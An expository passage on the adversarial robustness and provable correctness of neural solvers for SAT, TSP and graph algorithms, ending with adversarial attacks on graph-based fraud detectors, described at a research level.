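Satisfiability and tour solvers allow a test of the third prediction, because the attacker can work out the new answer without solving the changed problem. Geisler and colleagues found that adversarial changes to 0.2% of the literals in satisfiable formulas made NeuroSAT miss more than half of them. Random changes of the same size hardly affected it. This looks more like an exploitable weakness than the component counter's sensitivity to random edits does.

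However, NeuroSAT's accuracy falls on larger formulas even without an attacker. It was trained on formulas with 10 to 40 variables and classified 89.1% of new ones correctly. Its accuracy was 81.1% with 50 to 100 variables and 64.4% with 100 to 300, compared with 50% for guessing.

Geisler and colleagues then trained NeuroSAT for ten more epochs (passes through the training data) with attacked versions of 5% of the formulas. They kept these attacks weak because strong ones harmed training. As a control, they trained another model on 10% more ordinary formulas.

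| Test formulas | Regular training | 10% more data | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–40 variables | 89.1% | 89.1% | 89.6% |
| 10–40 variables, attacked | 50.0% | 49.6% | 54.0% |
| 50–100 variables | 81.1% | 81.2% | 82.7% |
| 50–100 variables, attacked | 39.4% | 37.9% | 44.4% |
| 100–300 variables | 64.4% | 65.3% | 67.0% |
| SATLIB, an outside benchmark | 66.1% | 66.2% | 63.7% |

Adversarial training raised NeuroSAT's accuracy on unattacked formulas larger than any in the training set, and it helped more than adding ordinary training data. This is consistent with NeuroSAT having had gaps in what it had learned. SATLIB is the exception, but its 2.4-point drop is within the variation between training runs. All the gains are small, and the model still misclassified nearly half of the attacked formulas with 10 to 40 variables.

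Geisler and colleagues suggest three possible causes: the training formulas may cover only an easier version of the problem, they may contain superficial clues to the answer, or the network may not be expressive enough. Limited expressiveness will almost certainly matter eventually, because NeuroSAT is fast and satisfiability is NP-hard. Since "never learned the rule" describes any fast solver for such a problem, it is more useful to ask how often the solver fails on the problems people need to solve.

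Tour solvers had similar trouble. DTSP, a network that decides whether a tour of a requested length exists, was fooled by five added cities in most cases where one did. A second network, ConvTSP, proposes a tour, and adding five cities made its tours more than 2% longer than the shortest possible. A hand-written rule that repeatedly inserts the farthest city produces tours 2.3% longer than the shortest on ordinary problems, so the attack removed most of the benefit of using a network.

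Such failures can be found without attacks. *Generative Modeling for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning on the Traveling Salesman Problem* (2025) describes realistic arrangements of cities on which existing neural solvers consistently do badly. Training on a wider variety of arrangements helped, mostly in the worst cases. Zhou and colleagues found that their adversarially trained group of routing networks did better on benchmark problems unlike the training data.

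### Reasoners that are provably correct on every input

Neural algorithmic reasoning trains a network to imitate a known algorithm step by step. The training data include the algorithm's final answers and its intermediate states, called hints. Breadth-first search, for example, starts at one node and in each round visits the unvisited neighbours of the nodes visited so far. The hints record which nodes it has visited after each round.

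Hints alone often don't produce a reliable algorithm. The message-passing network GIN, trained on graphs of up to 16 nodes, had to predict, for each node, which node the search had reached it from. On graphs with 1,600 nodes, it was right for 86.5% of nodes but didn't get any graph entirely right.

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, restrict what the network can do internally:

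- After each step, every node and edge must be in one of a small, fixed set of states.
- Each node receives a message from only one neighbour per step, the one with the highest attention score.
- Numbers such as edge weights stay outside these states. The network can use them to choose between equally ranked neighbours, and can copy or add them, but it can't blend them into its internal vectors.

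These restrictions make it possible to check the trained network exhaustively. Yandex Research's *Discrete neural algorithmic reasoning* explains the check for breadth-first search, which needs two node states, discovered and undiscovered, and two edge states. Leaving out the edge states, the check has three parts:

1. For an undiscovered node, a discovered neighbour always gets a higher attention score than an undiscovered one.
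2. An undiscovered node becomes discovered if its message comes from a discovered neighbour, and otherwise stays undiscovered.
3. A discovered node stays discovered whatever message it receives.

If all three hold, then after $t$ rounds the discovered nodes are exactly those within $t$ steps of the start. This is true at $t=0$, when only the starting node is discovered. If it is true after $t$ rounds, every node at distance $t+1$ has a discovered neighbour and is discovered in the next round, while nodes further away have no discovered neighbour and are not. This argument doesn't depend on the size of the graph, so checking a few cases proves the result for all graphs.

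A network that exactly reproduces a correct graph algorithm has no adversarial examples when its output is judged against the true answer for the changed graph. An attacker can add or delete any number of edges, and the network's output will still match the algorithm's.

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova trained networks for six tasks, including shortest paths, minimum spanning trees and depth-first search. All of them scored 100% on graphs of up to 1,600 nodes, over five training runs. Training isn't guaranteed to succeed, but the check would reveal a failed run. The network also receives the number of steps from the real algorithm, so it doesn't have to determine when to stop.

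The method needs hints for every step of a known algorithm, and those steps must fit the available states and operations. Without hints, networks never reached a perfect validation score, even on breadth-first search. Networks with $k$ node states tended to use them as labels for distance from the start node, and made errors beyond distance $k$. *Tackling GNARLy Problems* (2025) also notes that the need for correct labels limits this kind of training on NP-hard problems to small examples or approximate algorithms. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova didn't test pattern counting.

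*Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough* (Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi, 2026) shows why the discrete states matter. They trained an ordinary recurrent network on breadth-first search 23 times from different random starts. Six of the models reproduced every hint on all 6,000 training graphs but failed on long chains of dense clusters. One of them was exact for the first 15 steps, then began marking nodes as reached too early, and by step 17 had marked the whole graph.

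The number of edges at each node, an input the task doesn't need, caused the failure. Fixing this input at a typical value, without retraining, made all six models exact on every test set. Adding 200 dense graphs to the training data also prevented the failure. Neither explanation fits these models neatly, because their weights contained both a correct search rule and a harmful response to large numbers of edges.

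Other researchers have looked for guarantees that don't require discrete states. Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues (2026), in *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?*, bound a model's error on any input $x$ by comparing it with a nearby training input $x_i$:

$$|f(x)-f^*(x)| \le |f(x)-f(x_i)| + |f(x_i)-f^*(x_i)| + |f^*(x_i)-f^*(x)|.$$

The middle term is the training error. The other two are small if neither the model nor the true rule changes quickly between similar inputs. The bound therefore covers graphs of every size if each is close to some graph in a finite training set. For a fixed number of steps $K$ of the Bellman–Ford shortest-path algorithm, $K+1$ suitable training graphs are enough. The theorem doesn't guarantee that ordinary training will reach the low loss it requires, but in the experiments the error was no larger on 1,024-node graphs than on 64-node graphs.

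Counting doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. Wittig and colleagues prove this for a node's number of edges, and the same argument works for triangles. Complete graphs with 3, 4, 5 and 6 nodes have 1, 4, 10 and 20 triangles, and the count keeps growing as nodes are added. If the count can't change quickly between similar graphs, all these graphs must be at least some fixed distance apart, so no finite training set can come close to every one. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so counting may still be learnable.

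*Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* (2026) proves exact results for breadth-first search, depth-first search and Bellman–Ford by encoding each algorithm's instructions in the training data. The proofs apply to infinitely wide networks, and the size of the node features limits how large a graph the network can process correctly.

### When an attacker stands to gain

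For counting and routing, it is usually more useful to treat the failures as evidence that the model never learned the task. Few people would gain from fooling a GNN that counts triangles, since exact algorithms exist. The failures matter because they show that the model may also be wrong on ordinary new graphs.

Fraud detection is different because average accuracy is a poor guide to the losses from fraud. Dai and colleagues point out that with so many transactions a day, fraudsters can make a large profit even if only one in a million is fraudulent. A criminal needs to find only one kind of transaction that the model reliably misses, and can then use it repeatedly.

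A model can also be open to attack after learning everything it can from data that contains no deception. A criminal who befriends enough creditworthy people can fool a bank's classifier even if it is Bayes-optimal, and more of the same data wouldn't help. The bank would need examples of such deception, or evidence that is hard to fake.

The attacker may not need much access either. On the Finance network, Dai and colleagues trained their attack on one set of transactions and used it on 800 others without querying the GCN about them. Deleting one edge per transaction cut accuracy from 91.9% to 89.1%, while the worst possible deletions would have cut it to 88.9%. A real fraudster would still need to remove those links from the records.

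Training the GCN with randomly deleted edges, a defence that adds little computation, raised its accuracy under a gradient-based attack from 86.3% to 87.3% on the first set of transactions. Its accuracy without an attack barely changed. These figures assume that the deletions left every true label unchanged, which no program could check. Someone using a model to count triangles can catch a wrong answer by recounting, but a bank may learn that a payment was fraudulent only when the customer complains.
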